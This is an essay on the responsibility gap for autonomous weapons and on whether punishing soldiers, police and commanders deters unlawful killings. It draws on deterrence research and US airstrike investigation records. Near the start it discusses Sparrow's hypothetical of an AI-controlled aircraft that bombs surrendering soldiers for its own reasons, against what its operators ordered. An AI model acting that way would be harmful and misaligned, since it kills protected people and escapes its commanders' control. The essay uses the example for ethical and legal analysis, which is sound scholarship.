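# Whether human accountability deters harm in war and policing, and what that means for AI responsibility gaps

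## The responsibility gap argument and what it assumes about people

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. One long-standing objection to such weapons is that they can create what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes a wrong or a harm and no person fairly bears responsibility for it. A soldier who murders a prisoner can be put on trial, but if an autonomous weapon kills a prisoner, there may be nobody a court could fairly convict. Critics often add a practical worry, that the prospect of punishment restrains soldiers and police officers and that machines would remove this restraint. Whether they are right depends partly on how often soldiers and police officers are punished for unlawful killings.

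The best-known example comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), which imagines an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly signalled that they want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The system has an accurate picture of the situation and its own reasons for attacking, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that the bombing would frighten the troops watching. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. But the programmer neither wanted the attack nor could have predicted it, the officer who launched the aircraft did not order the attack, and putting the aircraft on trial seems absurd.

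Weapons with their own reasons for killing were science fiction in 2007, but weapons that find their own targets have since killed people. In November 2026, *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) described a swarm of ten drones that struck a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine two years earlier, killing at least two combatants, and an attack in Zaporizhzhia in July that killed three civilians. *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare* (Overton, 2026) recounts how governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations for 13 years without agreeing on binding rules.

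### Control and the learning machine

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) introduced the argument for machines in general, not specifically for weapons. It starts from the ordinary rule that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives. This rule gives clear results for most machines. The operator learns from the manual what the machine will do, and that knowledge transfers control from the manufacturer to her. For example, a man who burns down his house with a candle that works normally is to blame for the fire, but the manufacturer is to blame if the candle explodes.

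Machines that learn disrupt this division. Matthias imagined a Mars rover that films the terrain it crosses, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses those records to choose later routes. One day it drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm suited the task and that he implemented it correctly, since the rover's decision rested on data it collected after landing. Matthias gave similar examples of an adaptive lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor and a robot dog that learns to gallop to save battery power, then runs into a child.

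The stories depend on Matthias's claim that programmers have less control over systems that learn. A programmer who writes every line of code can inspect the program and correct it. If she trains a neural network instead, she cannot read off what it has learned and has to test it with inputs. With reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and error while in use, she has to permit mistakes because the system learns from them. Matthias denied that good statistics would help, because even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, there is no guarantee that a particular lift will.

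This last step is open to doubt, because people do answer for knowingly taking statistical risks. Matthias partly conceded this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising the dangers. This concession shifts the question from who controlled the lift that day to who decided to install such a lift, which can usually be answered.

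He thought society could not do without learning machines and would have to adapt its morals and laws, so he did not want to ban them. He was troubled by the injustice of blaming people for things they could not control, and his argument did not depend on deterrence.

### Programmer, commander, machine

Sparrow applied the problem to war and argued that autonomous weapons should be prohibited. His main premise is that a war can be just only if someone can bear responsibility for the deaths in it. He allowed for accidents in which nobody is at fault, but objected to any weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible. To show that autonomous weapons do this, he examined each candidate for responsibility in turn.

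Sparrow thought it fair to blame the programmers only if they were negligent, and they may not have been. If they told the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever deploys it anyway takes on the responsibility. And a system that learns from experience will, by design, make some choices that its makers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compared blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

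Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, and Sparrow agreed with them about the weapons that existed in 2007. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will miss their target, and he answers for the people they kill. If "autonomous" only means "somewhat unpredictable", the same reasoning covers an autonomous weapon. But the advertised advantage of these weapons is that they choose targets themselves, and choose well. To the extent that they do choose, the officer's orders influence the attack but don't determine it, so he would be punished for a decision he did not make.

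The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow assumed that punishment has to make the offender suffer in a way that other people find morally compelling. By this standard, we could punish an aircraft for dropping a bomb only if we would feel that we owed it compensation on learning that a different aircraft had dropped it. A machine that met this standard would be a moral person. Its destruction would then matter as much as a soldier's death, and there would be little point in sending it to war in a soldier's place.

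Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes real decisions, so the adults who sent him do not fully control what he does, yet he understands too little to deserve punishment. Sparrow expected machines to remain in this intermediate position for the foreseeable future. An army could decide to hold the commander responsible anyway, but that would be unfair to the commander. It would also be unfair to the dead to hold no one responsible.

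The step about the commander is the most open to challenge, because it depends on what autonomy means. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) uses a distinction from the legal scholar Neha Jain. A strongly autonomous system acts for its own internal reasons and in light of its own experience. An emergently autonomous system is merely hard to predict, because its behaviour depends on sensor data and probabilistic reasoning. Sparrow's surrender case assumes strong autonomy, but nothing reported about the drones at Bakhmut goes beyond the emergent kind. In remarks quoted by Castellanos-Jankiewicz, their maker said of the area selected for attack, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Whoever selects that area has made a decision he can answer for, so Sparrow's own artillery comparison seems to hold for these drones.

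Sparrow granted that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a time, but he expected the speed of battle and radio jamming to eventually remove that person from the decision. He also saw a smaller version of the gap wherever a pilot relies on software to label the aircraft on his screen as friend or foe. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) raises this concern about decision-support systems, which propose targets to a person who makes the formal decision. It cites reporting that Israeli intelligence officers spent around 20 seconds on each name that a system called Lavender proposed for attack in Gaza.

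### Kinds of liability and states of mind

Lawyers ask a narrower question than philosophers do: who would have to explain the killing, to whom, and at what risk? Accountability in this sense means having to explain an act to someone who can impose consequences for it. A sanction is any penalty that follows a finding of fault, such as a reprimand, damages or prison.

A police officer who shoots and kills an unarmed man can face several kinds of liability at once. A prosecutor may charge him with manslaughter (criminal liability), which can end in prison. The dead man's family may sue him or the city for money (civil liability). His force may demote or dismiss him even without a conviction (disciplinary liability). Under international law, the country as a whole may also bear state responsibility. Failing to investigate an unlawful killing can by itself breach a state's human rights obligations,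 but state responsibility does not require any particular person to lose a job or go to jail.

Criminal liability also requires a mental element, the state of mind that turns a harmful act into a crime. There are four main ones. Suppose a pilot bombs a house and kills the family inside:

- **Intent:** he bombs the house in order to kill the family.
- **Knowledge:** he is after the weapons in the cellar, but is practically certain that the family will die.
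- **Recklessness:** he realises there is a substantial risk that the family is at home, and bombs anyway.
- **Negligence:** the possibility never occurs to him, though a competent pilot would have checked.

The mental state a prosecutor has to prove depends on the crime. As Danaher explains, murder requires an intention to kill or to cause grievous bodily harm, while recklessness can be enough for manslaughter. The laws of war also allow attacks that kill civilians if the target is military and the expected civilian harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage, so the pilot who knew the family would die may have committed no crime.

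There is no responsibility gap when a commander sends out an autonomous weapon to massacre prisoners, or knowing that it will. Criminal law has long held people responsible for crimes they commit through an innocent agent. In Danaher's example, a woman who mixes poison into the sugar and asks her ten-year-old son to put some in his father's tea is the murderer.

Prosecution becomes difficult when nobody intended the deaths or knew they would happen. A prosecutor then has to prove recklessness or negligence, and lawyers disagree about whether the commander must have foreseen the deaths of these particular people or only that civilians might die. Every commander foresees some danger from a lethal weapon, so a low threshold would expose almost anyone who used one to prosecution. Danaher observes that this could discourage the development and use of such weapons, which their opponents would welcome.

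### What the law can and cannot reach

*Mind the Gap* (2015), a report by the advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, examines these channels and concludes that nearly all of them would fail. A weapon has no state of mind, and international courts generally try only human beings. An operator would be directly guilty only if he deployed the weapon intending to commit a crime. Command responsibility, a superior's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, would also fail on this reading, because a machine cannot commit the underlying crime.

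According to the report, civil claims are also unlikely to succeed. It focuses on the United States because the country is unusually favorable to plaintiffs. Even there, the government is immune from suits over policy choices, wartime combat and harm in foreign countries, and military contractors share much of that protection. A plaintiff who got past immunity would still have to prove that the weapon was defective. A civilian's death would not be enough proof, since a weapon that works as designed can also kill civilians lawfully. A no-fault fund could compensate victims, but it would not establish who was to blame.

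One of the examples counts against the report's thesis. A human crew aboard the warship USS Vincennes fired the missile that shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, yet immunity stopped the passengers' heirs from suing the US government and also protected the manufacturer of the air-defence weapon. Much of the gap in civil accountability therefore already exists when people make the decisions, and autonomy would widen it only slightly.

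Human Rights Watch also accepts that the state using an autonomous weapon would bear state responsibility "relatively easily". It fears losing personal accountability, which it says serves to deter future crimes and give victims retribution. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) restates the case in terms of the victim's right to a remedy, extends it to policing, and adds that operators cannot foresee what an opaque AI system will do. It acknowledges that soldiers and police officers violate rights too, "sometimes egregiously", but argues that people can "face, understand, and abide by the consequences of their actions".

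The 2015 report makes the same comparison, noting that when a soldier commits a crime his commander had no reason to expect, a court can still hold the soldier himself responsible. Both reports are concerned with whether someone can be held responsible, not how often anyone is.

### Two arguments under one name

The responsibility gap argument mixes two claims. The first is that the gap is wrong in itself. Sparrow wrote that if nobody accepts responsibility for killing enemies, or could be made to, we treat them "like vermin", and that their families are entitled to know who killed them and why. This claim requires only that a responsible person exists. An army that never punished murderers would still meet that requirement, because the murderers would be responsible and a court could have tried them. Low conviction rates therefore cannot refute the claim, though they suggest that families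 often don't get the answers they are entitled to.

The other claim is that without someone to punish there is no deterrence, so more people die. Sparrow also made this claim, predicting "disastrous consequences" for the conduct of war if nobody could identify those responsible for war crimes. Human Rights Watch relies heavily on it and cites the legal scholar Dinah Shelton for the finding that offences fall as consequences become more certain.

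This second claim rests on the empirical premise that courts, commanders and police chiefs punish unlawful killers often enough to affect other people's behavior. If they punished half of all offenders, replacing soldiers with machines for which nobody answers would lose a great deal of deterrence. Little would be lost if they punished one in a thousand, and the case against the machines would then have to rest on the first claim or some other argument. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller has demanded a human baseline of this kind from critics of autonomous weapons.

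A machine does not fear prison, so accountability can deter only the people who design, buy and launch it. If they are guilty of anything, it will mostly be carelessness far from where the harm occurs. How armies treat a soldier who shoots a prisoner is therefore relevant, but how they treat an officer who approves a strike on the wrong car may be a better guide.

Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, doubts that the premise holds. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard had proposed closing the gap by having someone accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Chomanski replied that accepting responsibility means little in an institution that seldom imposes consequences on the people who bear it. His main example is the American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and for which the Pentagon punished nobody.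 One case cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that identifiable people can be in charge and still face no sanction.

### Why war and policing are the test

War and policing are the two fields in which states license people to use lethal force. Soldiers may kill enemy fighters, and police officers may shoot to stop an imminent threat to life. Because the licence is so broad, an investigator who finds that someone was killed must still show that the killing fell outside it. A machine doing the same work would operate under the same licence.

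The law also requires accountability in both fields. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to prosecute grave breaches such as the wilful targeting of civilians, and human rights law obliges them to investigate arbitrary killings by the police. Carrying out these duties produces records of investigations, charges, trials and dismissals, which researchers can count. A sanction rate is the share of incidents, cases or suspects that end in a sanction, so it depends heavily on which of these is used as the base. An army that convicts most of the soldiers it tries may still have a very low sanction rate per unlawful death if few such deaths lead to a trial.

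War and policing are not typical of working life. Soldiers and police officers often answer first to colleagues, who may sympathise with them or have their own conduct to protect. If punishment turns out to be rare in these fields, that weakens the deterrence argument against armed machines, but it is much less relevant to lifts or the cancer-screening software that Matthias also discussed, where the people at fault would be engineers and doctors.

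## How the prospect of punishment is supposed to prevent harm

Deterrence is harm prevented because people expect a penalty, and the standard model of it comes from economics. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from anything else he could do with his time. On this view offenders have much the same motives as everybody else but face different costs and benefits. The penalty is one of the costs. Since the offender pays it only if a court convicts him, he discounts it by the chance of that happening:

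expected sanction = chance of being sanctioned × severity of the sanction

The model predicts that people will offend less when punishment becomes more likely or more severe. Becker said this doesn't require them to have perfect knowledge or to calculate very quickly.

The chance of a sanction is the product of several chances. For a soldier to go to jail for shooting a prisoner, someone has to notice and report the killing, an investigator has to look into it, a prosecutor has to bring charges, and a court has to convict. The criminologist Daniel Nagin describes these chances in *Deterrence* as conditional probabilities, because each is the chance that a case passes one stage given that it passed the stage before.

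Suppose, with invented numbers, that soldiers in some army unlawfully kill 1,000 people. Witnesses report 300 of the killings, and investigators take up half of those (150). Prosecutors bring charges in a fifth of the investigated cases (30), and courts convict in half of the trials (15). A soldier who kills unlawfully in this army therefore has a 1.5% chance of conviction, even though courts convict half of the people they try. If the sentence is ten years, his expected sanction is 1.5% of 120 months, or 1.8 months.

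If witnesses reported 60% of killings instead of 30%, the chance of conviction would double to 3% and the expected sanction to 3.6 months. Doubling the sentence to twenty years would have the same effect on the expected sanction, and it is much easier because a legislature can do it with a vote. Some stages also have more room for improvement than others. Perfect reporting alone would raise the chance of conviction to 5%, and charging every investigated suspect would raise it to 7.5%, but convicting every defendant would raise it only to 3%.

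The tie between certainty and severity depends on the offender minding twenty years in prison exactly twice as much as ten. Becker's full version allows for people who don't. It measures outcomes in utility, meaning how much the person values them. If Y is what the offence is worth to him, f the punishment, p the chance of conviction and U his utility function, then the expected utility of the offence is

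p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

which rearranges to

U(Y) − p × [U(Y) − U(Y − f)]

This is the value of getting away with it, minus the chance of conviction (p) times how much worse off a conviction would leave him. Doubling p always doubles the amount subtracted, but doubling the sentence (f) from ten years to twenty does so only if the second ten years hurt as much as the first. A man who thinks mostly about the near future, or who expects to lose his career and marriage in the first year anyway, cares less about the second decade, so a higher chance of conviction deters him more than a longer sentence. A man who dreads the worst case above everything responds more to the longer sentence.

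The model therefore leaves open whether the chance of punishment or its severity matters more. Becker reported that people with judicial experience generally thought the chance mattered more, and that none of the prominent theories of crime explained why. Durlauf and Nagin compare the two by holding the product of chance and sentence length constant. In effect, they ask whether a 3% chance of ten years in prison deters more or less than a 1.5% chance of twenty.

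### Certainty, severity and speed

Later research has mostly supported the judges' view. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017) reviews the economic studies and describes the evidence for deterrence as mixed. It reports considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to the availability of decent legal work, but much less evidence that crime responds to the severity of penalties.

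Some of the best tests of severity use a sudden jump in the penalty. In Florida, offenders move from juvenile to adult courts on their eighteenth birthday and face much harsher punishment. Nagin describes a study by Lee and McCrary that looked for an abrupt fall in offending at that age and found one too small to distinguish from zero. In Richmond, Virginia, prosecutors sent felons who committed gun crimes to federal court for longer sentences, with no apparent effect on homicide. California's three-strikes law had somewhat more effect. People with two strikes, who faced 25 years or more for a third, had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of a lesser offense.

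A short sentence can be a strong deterrent when it is nearly certain. In a randomised trial that Nagin also reviews, people who owed court fines became much more likely to pay when they faced imminent jail for not paying, even for a brief stay. He concludes that the first increments of punishment deter, but that lengthening an already long sentence adds little. For a soldier or police officer who expects no penalty at all, the most important change is therefore probably to make them expect some penalty.

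The evidence that more certain punishment deters crime comes largely from changes in the number of police on the street. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robberies rose sharply, but fraud, which visible patrols do less to prevent, rose less. Terrorism alerts in Washington put perhaps 50% more police around the National Mall in 2002 and 2003, and crime there fell. A randomised experiment that roughly doubled patrols at high-crime locations reduced calls about crime by 6% to 13%.

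All of this concerns the chance of getting caught. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) calls that chance "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment", but Nagin stresses that we learn almost nothing from the research about later stages, such as the chance of conviction after an arrest. This is a serious limitation for war and policing. Unlike a burglar, who hopes to stay unidentified, a police officer who shoots someone in the street has usually given his name to a dispatcher, and a soldier's unit often knows who fired. They can still doubt whether anyone will investigate, charge or convict them, and criminology offers much less evidence about those doubts.

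Nagin also suggests that arrest deters partly because it damages people's standing with friends, family and employers, whatever the court later decides. That may not apply to soldiers either. If a soldier's comrades think he did nothing wrong, an arrest may do little harm to his standing with the people whose opinion he values most.

Researchers disagree about how much the speed of punishment matters. Tyler (2024) ranks it behind certainty and ahead of severity. The Danish Ministry of Justice's literature review *The effects of punishment in relation to offenders, the population and victims* (2022) found that studies of speed in the general population were of low quality and tended to show no effect or an uncertain one. Hawaii's HOPE programme, which promised people on probation certain and immediate punishment for violations, had encouraging results, but later trials failed to replicate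 them.

*Swiftness and Delay of Punishment* (Dušek and Traxler, 2024) is probably the cleanest test of whether faster punishment deters better. Dušek and Traxler worked with the traffic authority of Říčany, a town near Prague, where software randomly chose which of 11,250 speeding tickets clerks would send within four days and which they would hold, typically for two to four weeks. After a ticket arrived, the car's likelihood of speeding again fell by 34% to 44%, and the effect lasted. The delay made no detectable difference, and neither did an earlier backlog that had delayed tickets by up to three months. Before seeing the results, 48% of the crime scholars whom Dušek and Traxler surveyed had said that swift punishment plays a major role in deterrence, although more than half of those surveyed knew of little or no evidence for it. Three months is very short compared with the years that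 a war crimes case can take, so the study can't show whether a verdict a decade later deters anyone.

### Beliefs about the risk

People can respond only to the risk of punishment they believe they face. An army that disciplined soldiers in secret could double its sanction rate without deterring any more of them. One notorious trial might frighten thousands of soldiers even if it barely changed the rate.

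Beliefs follow reality to some extent. *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime* (Apel 2022) reports that people know the legal penalties imperfectly but notice changes in enforcement, particularly for things they do themselves, and that they revise their estimates after they or other people have encounters with the law. These revisions may be smaller than a lawmaker would expect. In a survey of young American men that Nagin discusses, those who reached the age of adult criminal responsibility raised their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by only 5.2 percentage points on average, and there was no convincing evidence that they offended less.

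Some police forces therefore try to change beliefs directly. In Boston's Operation Ceasefire, officers called gang members to meetings and told them that if any of them committed serious violence, the authorities would use every legal means against the whole gang. *Focused deterrence can reduce crime* reviews 50 controlled evaluations of such programmes and reports 23% less crime in the treated groups than in the comparison groups. The programmes change several things at once, so it is hard to know how much of the difference is due to the threat.

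Apel also finds that the connection between perceived risk and behaviour can weaken in emotionally or socially charged situations. Soldiers on a patrol that has just lost a friend are in such a situation. An officer approving targets from an office, or an engineer deciding whether a weapon has had enough testing, has more time to think about consequences. If Apel's finding applies in these settings, the people who design and launch autonomous weapons may be easier to deter than riflemen, provided they believe that someone will hold them to account.

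### Why a sanction rate does not measure deterrence

If deterrence worked perfectly, nobody would offend, and an honest court would convict no one because any allegations would be false. A sanction rate of zero could therefore mean either that deterrence works perfectly or that offenders are never punished. Nagin makes a similar point about ordinary crime, where the number of arrests per reported offence leaves out crimes that people decided against because the risk looked too high.

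Real records are similarly ambiguous, because they show convictions as a share of allegations rather than of real offences. Two armies could each face 1,000 allegations of unlawful killing and rightly convict 15 soldiers, so both would publish a conviction rate of 1.5%. If 900 of the allegations against the first army are true, fewer than 2% of its real offences end in a conviction. If only 20 of those against the second are true, because most of the deaths were lawful or caused by someone else, 75% of its real offences do.

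Speeding tickets in Říčany sharply reduced speeding by the drivers who received them, even though most speeding went unpunished. The town's cameras recorded 13.5% of all rides as above the limit, but only 0.3% of all rides led to a ticket, or about one speeding ride in 45. This low rate doesn't mean the town has given up on its speed limits, since the authority ignores anyone less than 14 km/h over.

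To tell impunity from a shortage of real offences, someone outside the force has to re-examine a random sample of allegations, including those the force closed without charges, using evidence the force did not collect. This gives the share of real offences that are punished. If that share is 1.5%, the threat of punishment can be strong only if people greatly overestimate the risk or the penalty is enormous.

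Even this better rate does not show how many killings the threat of punishment prevented. Comparing places with high and low rates does not solve the problem, because crime also affects punishment. A brutal war, for example, can produce more cases than investigators can handle, which lowers the rate. Early studies of American states had this problem, and they also could not separate crimes prevented by fear of prison from crimes prevented because offenders were already locked up.

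Researchers get around the first problem by looking for a change in enforcement that is unrelated to the amount of crime, such as the one during the terrorism alerts in Washington, or by assigning enforcement at random. A government might give independent prosecutors control of cases in some military regions a year before others, so that researchers could compare the number of unlawful killings in the two groups. They would need a way of counting deaths that the reform itself didn't affect, because witnesses will report more killings to a prosecutor they trust, even if soldiers kill fewer people. Scholars have attempted broadly similar comparisons for international courts and police oversight.

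### Deliberate wrongs and errors

Becker's offender considers an offence and chooses it. People don't choose to make mistakes, but they do choose how much care to take, and the threat of punishment can affect that choice. The pilot in the earlier example bombs a house without it occurring to him that a family may be inside. If he expects to be punished for negligence, he has a reason to make a habit of watching a house for another hour before he attacks. But if he watches for the hour and sees nobody because the family is asleep in the cellar, the only threat that would save them is one that scares him out of attacking at all. A threat that strong would also stop attacks that the laws of war allow.

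There is little deterrence research on this, and Raskolnikov (2020) lists the offender's mental state among the well-known questions that the field has mostly overlooked. The closest evidence comes from traffic, where few drivers intend to hurt anyone. The tickets in Říčany made drivers more careful, and the Danish Ministry of Justice found that harsher penalties reduce reoffending for traffic violations, although prison has no such effect for most other crimes. Carelessness may be easier to deter than violence. However, a speed camera penalises every driver it records above the cutoff, whether or not anybody gets hurt. If the military investigates only after somebody has died, a pilot who skips his checks but kills nobody faces no inquiry.

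Punishing errors also gives people a reason to hide them. The crew and analysts behind a mistaken strike may be the first, and sometimes the only, people to know about it. Suppose the invented army doubles its sentence to twenty years and its soldiers respond by covering for one another, so that reports fall from 30% of killings to 15%. The chance of conviction halves to 0.75%, so the expected sanction stays at 1.8 months, but the army now hears about half as many killings. That is bad when the killings are deliberate murders, and it can be worse when they are mistakes, because an army that doesn't learn of a mistake can't correct the map, sensor or procedure behind it, and the next careful crew will repeat it.

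### Prevention without fear

A penalty can prevent harm without deterring anyone. Jailing a soldier or dismissing a police officer prevents any further harm that person would have done in the job. Criminologists call this incapacitation when it involves prison, and the Danish review describes its effects on crime as real but relatively small. Removal matters most where a few people do much of the harm. It also works on machines, even though they don't fear punishment, because an army can ground a faulty drone.

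Punishment has an expressive effect when a trial or penalty prevents harm by teaching or strengthening a norm. When a court martial convicts a soldier of shooting a prisoner, others in his regiment who had thought of such killings as part of war may come to see them as murder. They might then spare prisoners even when sure they would get away with killing them. In principle, one could distinguish this effect from fear of punishment by looking at how soldiers act when they think nobody is watching, since fear should fade then but an accepted norm should still restrain them.

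Punishment may also increase offending. *How Legal Punishment Affects Crime* (2025) distinguishes 13 mechanisms by which punishment may affect it, five that reduce offending and eight that increase it, and finds the evidence for many of them mixed and inconclusive. In *How Punishment Affects Crime*, van Rooij, Kuiper and Piquero include both socialising effects and delegitimising ones, in which punishment weakens the law's authority. Soldiers who think that a court has made a scapegoat of their commander may respect the court less afterwards. Sparrow thought it unfair to convict an officer for an attack that his autonomous weapon chose and he could not foresee. Such a conviction might therefore also weaken the norm that the trial was supposed to uphold.

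## Air strikes that kill civilians by mistake

An officer who approves an air strike, like someone who launches an autonomous weapon, is usually far from the target and relies on sensors to identify it. The best evidence on how a military treats these officers comes from the United States, largely because a reporter sued the Pentagon for its files.

### How the military examines a report

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3000.17* (2023), an instruction that covers all US military operations, sets out the current procedure for handling reports of civilian deaths. The reports go to a civilian harm assessment cell, a team at the headquarters that commands US forces in the region. They can come from the unit that fired, another government agency, an aid group, a journalist or a neighbour of the dead. The cell looks for a date, a time, a specific location and some sign that American forces were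 involved. If any of this is missing, the cell should ask the source for it where practicable.

Reviewers then compare the report with the military's data on its operations. If they find no American operation that could have caused the deaths, they can recommend closing the case. Otherwise the cell, or a unit the commander chooses, assesses whether American forces "more likely than not" killed or injured civilians. Nobody directly involved in the strike may take part. The commander or his delegate approves the result.

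A positive finding means that the strike probably hurt civilians, but it "does not in itself indicate" that anyone broke the law. The commander can order a fuller investigation if the assessment leaves questions open, the case is especially complex or significant, or there may have been misconduct. Credible signs that someone violated the laws of war are reported up the chain of command. If there are credible signs of a crime, the assessment stops and the cell or unit notifies military criminal investigators.

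Under the instruction, commanders keep their power to open investigations and administrative proceedings, so the chain of command still largely handles discipline short of a criminal charge. A commander may therefore have to judge his subordinates for a strike they made under his authority.

### What 1,311 assessments contain

In *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021), Azmat Khan, the *New York Times* reporter who sued, analysed 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments from the air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. They cover strikes between September 2014 and January 2018, before the current instruction, but assessors already used the "more likely than not" test.

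| In the 1,311 assessments | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Reports of civilian casualties that the military found credible | 216 |
| Credible cases with a recommendation for a full investigation | at most 25 (under 12%) |
| Possible violations of the rules of engagement | 1 |
| Findings of wrongdoing, or disciplinary action | 0 |
| Condolence payments | fewer than 12 |
| Cases in which investigators visited the site | 1 |
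| Cases in which investigators interviewed survivors or witnesses | 2 |

The sanction rate in these records is therefore zero, for both allegations and credible cases. The true rate could be somewhat higher, because an assessment comes early and may not include a reprimand issued months later. But even if every recommended investigation had led to a reprimand, at least 88% of the credible cases would have ended without one, unless commanders also punished people without a full investigation.

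Assessors rejected more than 1,000 other allegations, often on weak grounds. They closed about a quarter of these because the report lacked detail, and more than half because they found no matching strike or too many possible matches. The strike logs they searched were often incomplete. In January 2017 an officer looking into a strike on a funeral in Mosul searched the logs for strikes near the closest cemetery and closed the case. The mourners had gathered outside the dead man's home, and Khan found that the bomb had killed 11 people there. In another Mosul case, assessors relied on 82 seconds of video and concluded that no civilians had died. The Pentagon acknowledged in 2020, after years of questions from the newspaper, that the strike had killed 16.

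Reporters visited the sites of 60 credible incidents and about three dozen others that the military had rejected or not yet assessed. This resembles the outside re-examination needed to tell whether offenders are going unpunished or there are few real offences. Khan does not present the sites as a random sample, so we can't infer from them what share of the rejected allegations were true. But the visits do show that the military undercounted civilian deaths. For allegations that did not stem from an earlier investigation on the ground, the reporters found nearly twice as many deaths as the military had acknowledged.

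A spokesman for US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, replied that investigators may be unable to reach a blast site in hostile territory. That reasonably explains the missing site visits while Islamic State held the area. It is a less convincing reason for interviewing so few witnesses, since reporters later found many witnesses themselves.

In many of these cases, the command that approved the strike also examined it, and sometimes the unit that carried it out did. One analyst told Khan that when senior officers knew they had hit a bad target, they would often "tell the cameras to look somewhere else". If that is accurate, it complicates the argument that punishment leads people to hide their errors, because some officers apparently hid theirs even though the records contain no punishments. They may have wanted to protect their reputations or the campaign.

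The survivors got little from the process either. In July 2016 American forces bombed houses at Tokhar in northern Syria, believing that Islamic State fighters were gathering there. Khan documented more than 120 dead villagers. The military acknowledged between 7 and 24 deaths, found no negligence and authorised no payments. A government could pay for such deaths without proof of fault, but the current rules let commanders decide whether to offer anything.

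### Kunduz and Kabul

In October 2015 an Air Force gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and killed 42 staff and patients. The crew had been looking for another building, which Taliban fighters had seized. Central Command released its investigation the following April. It said that neither the crew nor the soldiers directing them had known they were attacking a hospital, and it blamed human error made worse by equipment and procedural failures. It accepted that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the laws of war, but it did not consider this a war crime because it reserved that label for intentional acts. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) reports that the military disciplined sixteen people. The penalties were administrative, such as reprimands and removal from command, and nobody faced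 criminal charges.

Chomanski's main example is the drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan. A drone team attacked a car because it believed the driver was an Islamic State operative carrying explosives. The driver worked for an American charity, and the children who died were from his family. Officials at first said they had destroyed a vehicle full of bombs. The Air Force's inspector general later called the strike an honest mistake. He found errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs), but no violation of law. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin then accepted two senior commanders' recommendation to punish nobody.

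The officials who made these decisions seem to have looked for broken rules and paid much less attention to the number of dead. They found breaches at Kunduz but not at Kabul or at Tokhar, which had the highest death toll of the three by Khan's count. There is a good argument for this approach, because penalising skipped checks encourages care, as a speed camera does. But it helps only if the checks are good. In Khan's records, analysts sometimes scanned an area for as little as 11 seconds before concluding that no civilians were present. An officer who approves a strike on that basis may have followed the procedure and be safe from discipline, even though 11 seconds of video can't show whether a family is asleep indoors.

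### When a mistake is a crime

An honest mistake of fact usually prevents a conviction for attacking civilians, or for launching an attack that causes excessive civilian harm, because the mental element is missing. A pilot who bombs a hospital sincerely believing it is a Taliban headquarters did not intend to attack a hospital. If the crime requires intent or knowledge, his belief doesn't have to be reasonable, although a court is less likely to accept that a foolish belief was sincere. The mistake is a defence only if the attack would have been lawful had the belief been true, so a pilot who bombs one hospital thinking it is another has no defence.

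Recklessness is different because a person can be mistaken while knowing that he might be wrong. Hathaway, a law professor at Yale, and Khan argue that some of the strikes governments call mistakes are therefore already war crimes. They acknowledge that the case law is not entirely consistent but find that several international courts have treated recklessness as sufficient intent. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did so when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over attacks on civilians during the siege of Sarajevo. But the International Criminal Court's statute requires intent and knowledge unless it provides otherwise, so whether a strike is a crime might depend on which court hears the case.

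The recklessness argument fits some strikes better than others. In June 2015 planners prepared an attack on a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, surrounded by occupied apartment houses. According to Khan, they changed the choice of weapons until their model predicted no civilian deaths, but failed to account for explosives the factory might contain. A secondary explosion helped kill as many as 70 people. If one of the planners realised that the factory might blow up and kill the neighbours, and went ahead without good reason to accept that risk, he may have been reckless. If the danger never occurred to any of them, they were at most negligent, and the argument does not apply to them.

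The Kabul strike is a harder case for Hathaway and Khan. Confirmation bias makes people overconfident, and an officer who is certain he is watching a bomber may not perceive a substantial risk that he is watching an aid worker. A recklessness standard would cover an officer who ignored his doubts, but it might not cover one who had convinced himself there was no reason for doubt. A court would need a negligence standard to convict the second officer.

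### Can one judge fault from the result?

The military's main defence is that a bad result does not prove a bad decision. Central Command's spokesman told Khan that an honest mistake made with "the best available information" is not in itself a reason for discipline. Defenders of autonomous weapons can make the same argument about lawful mistakes by machines.

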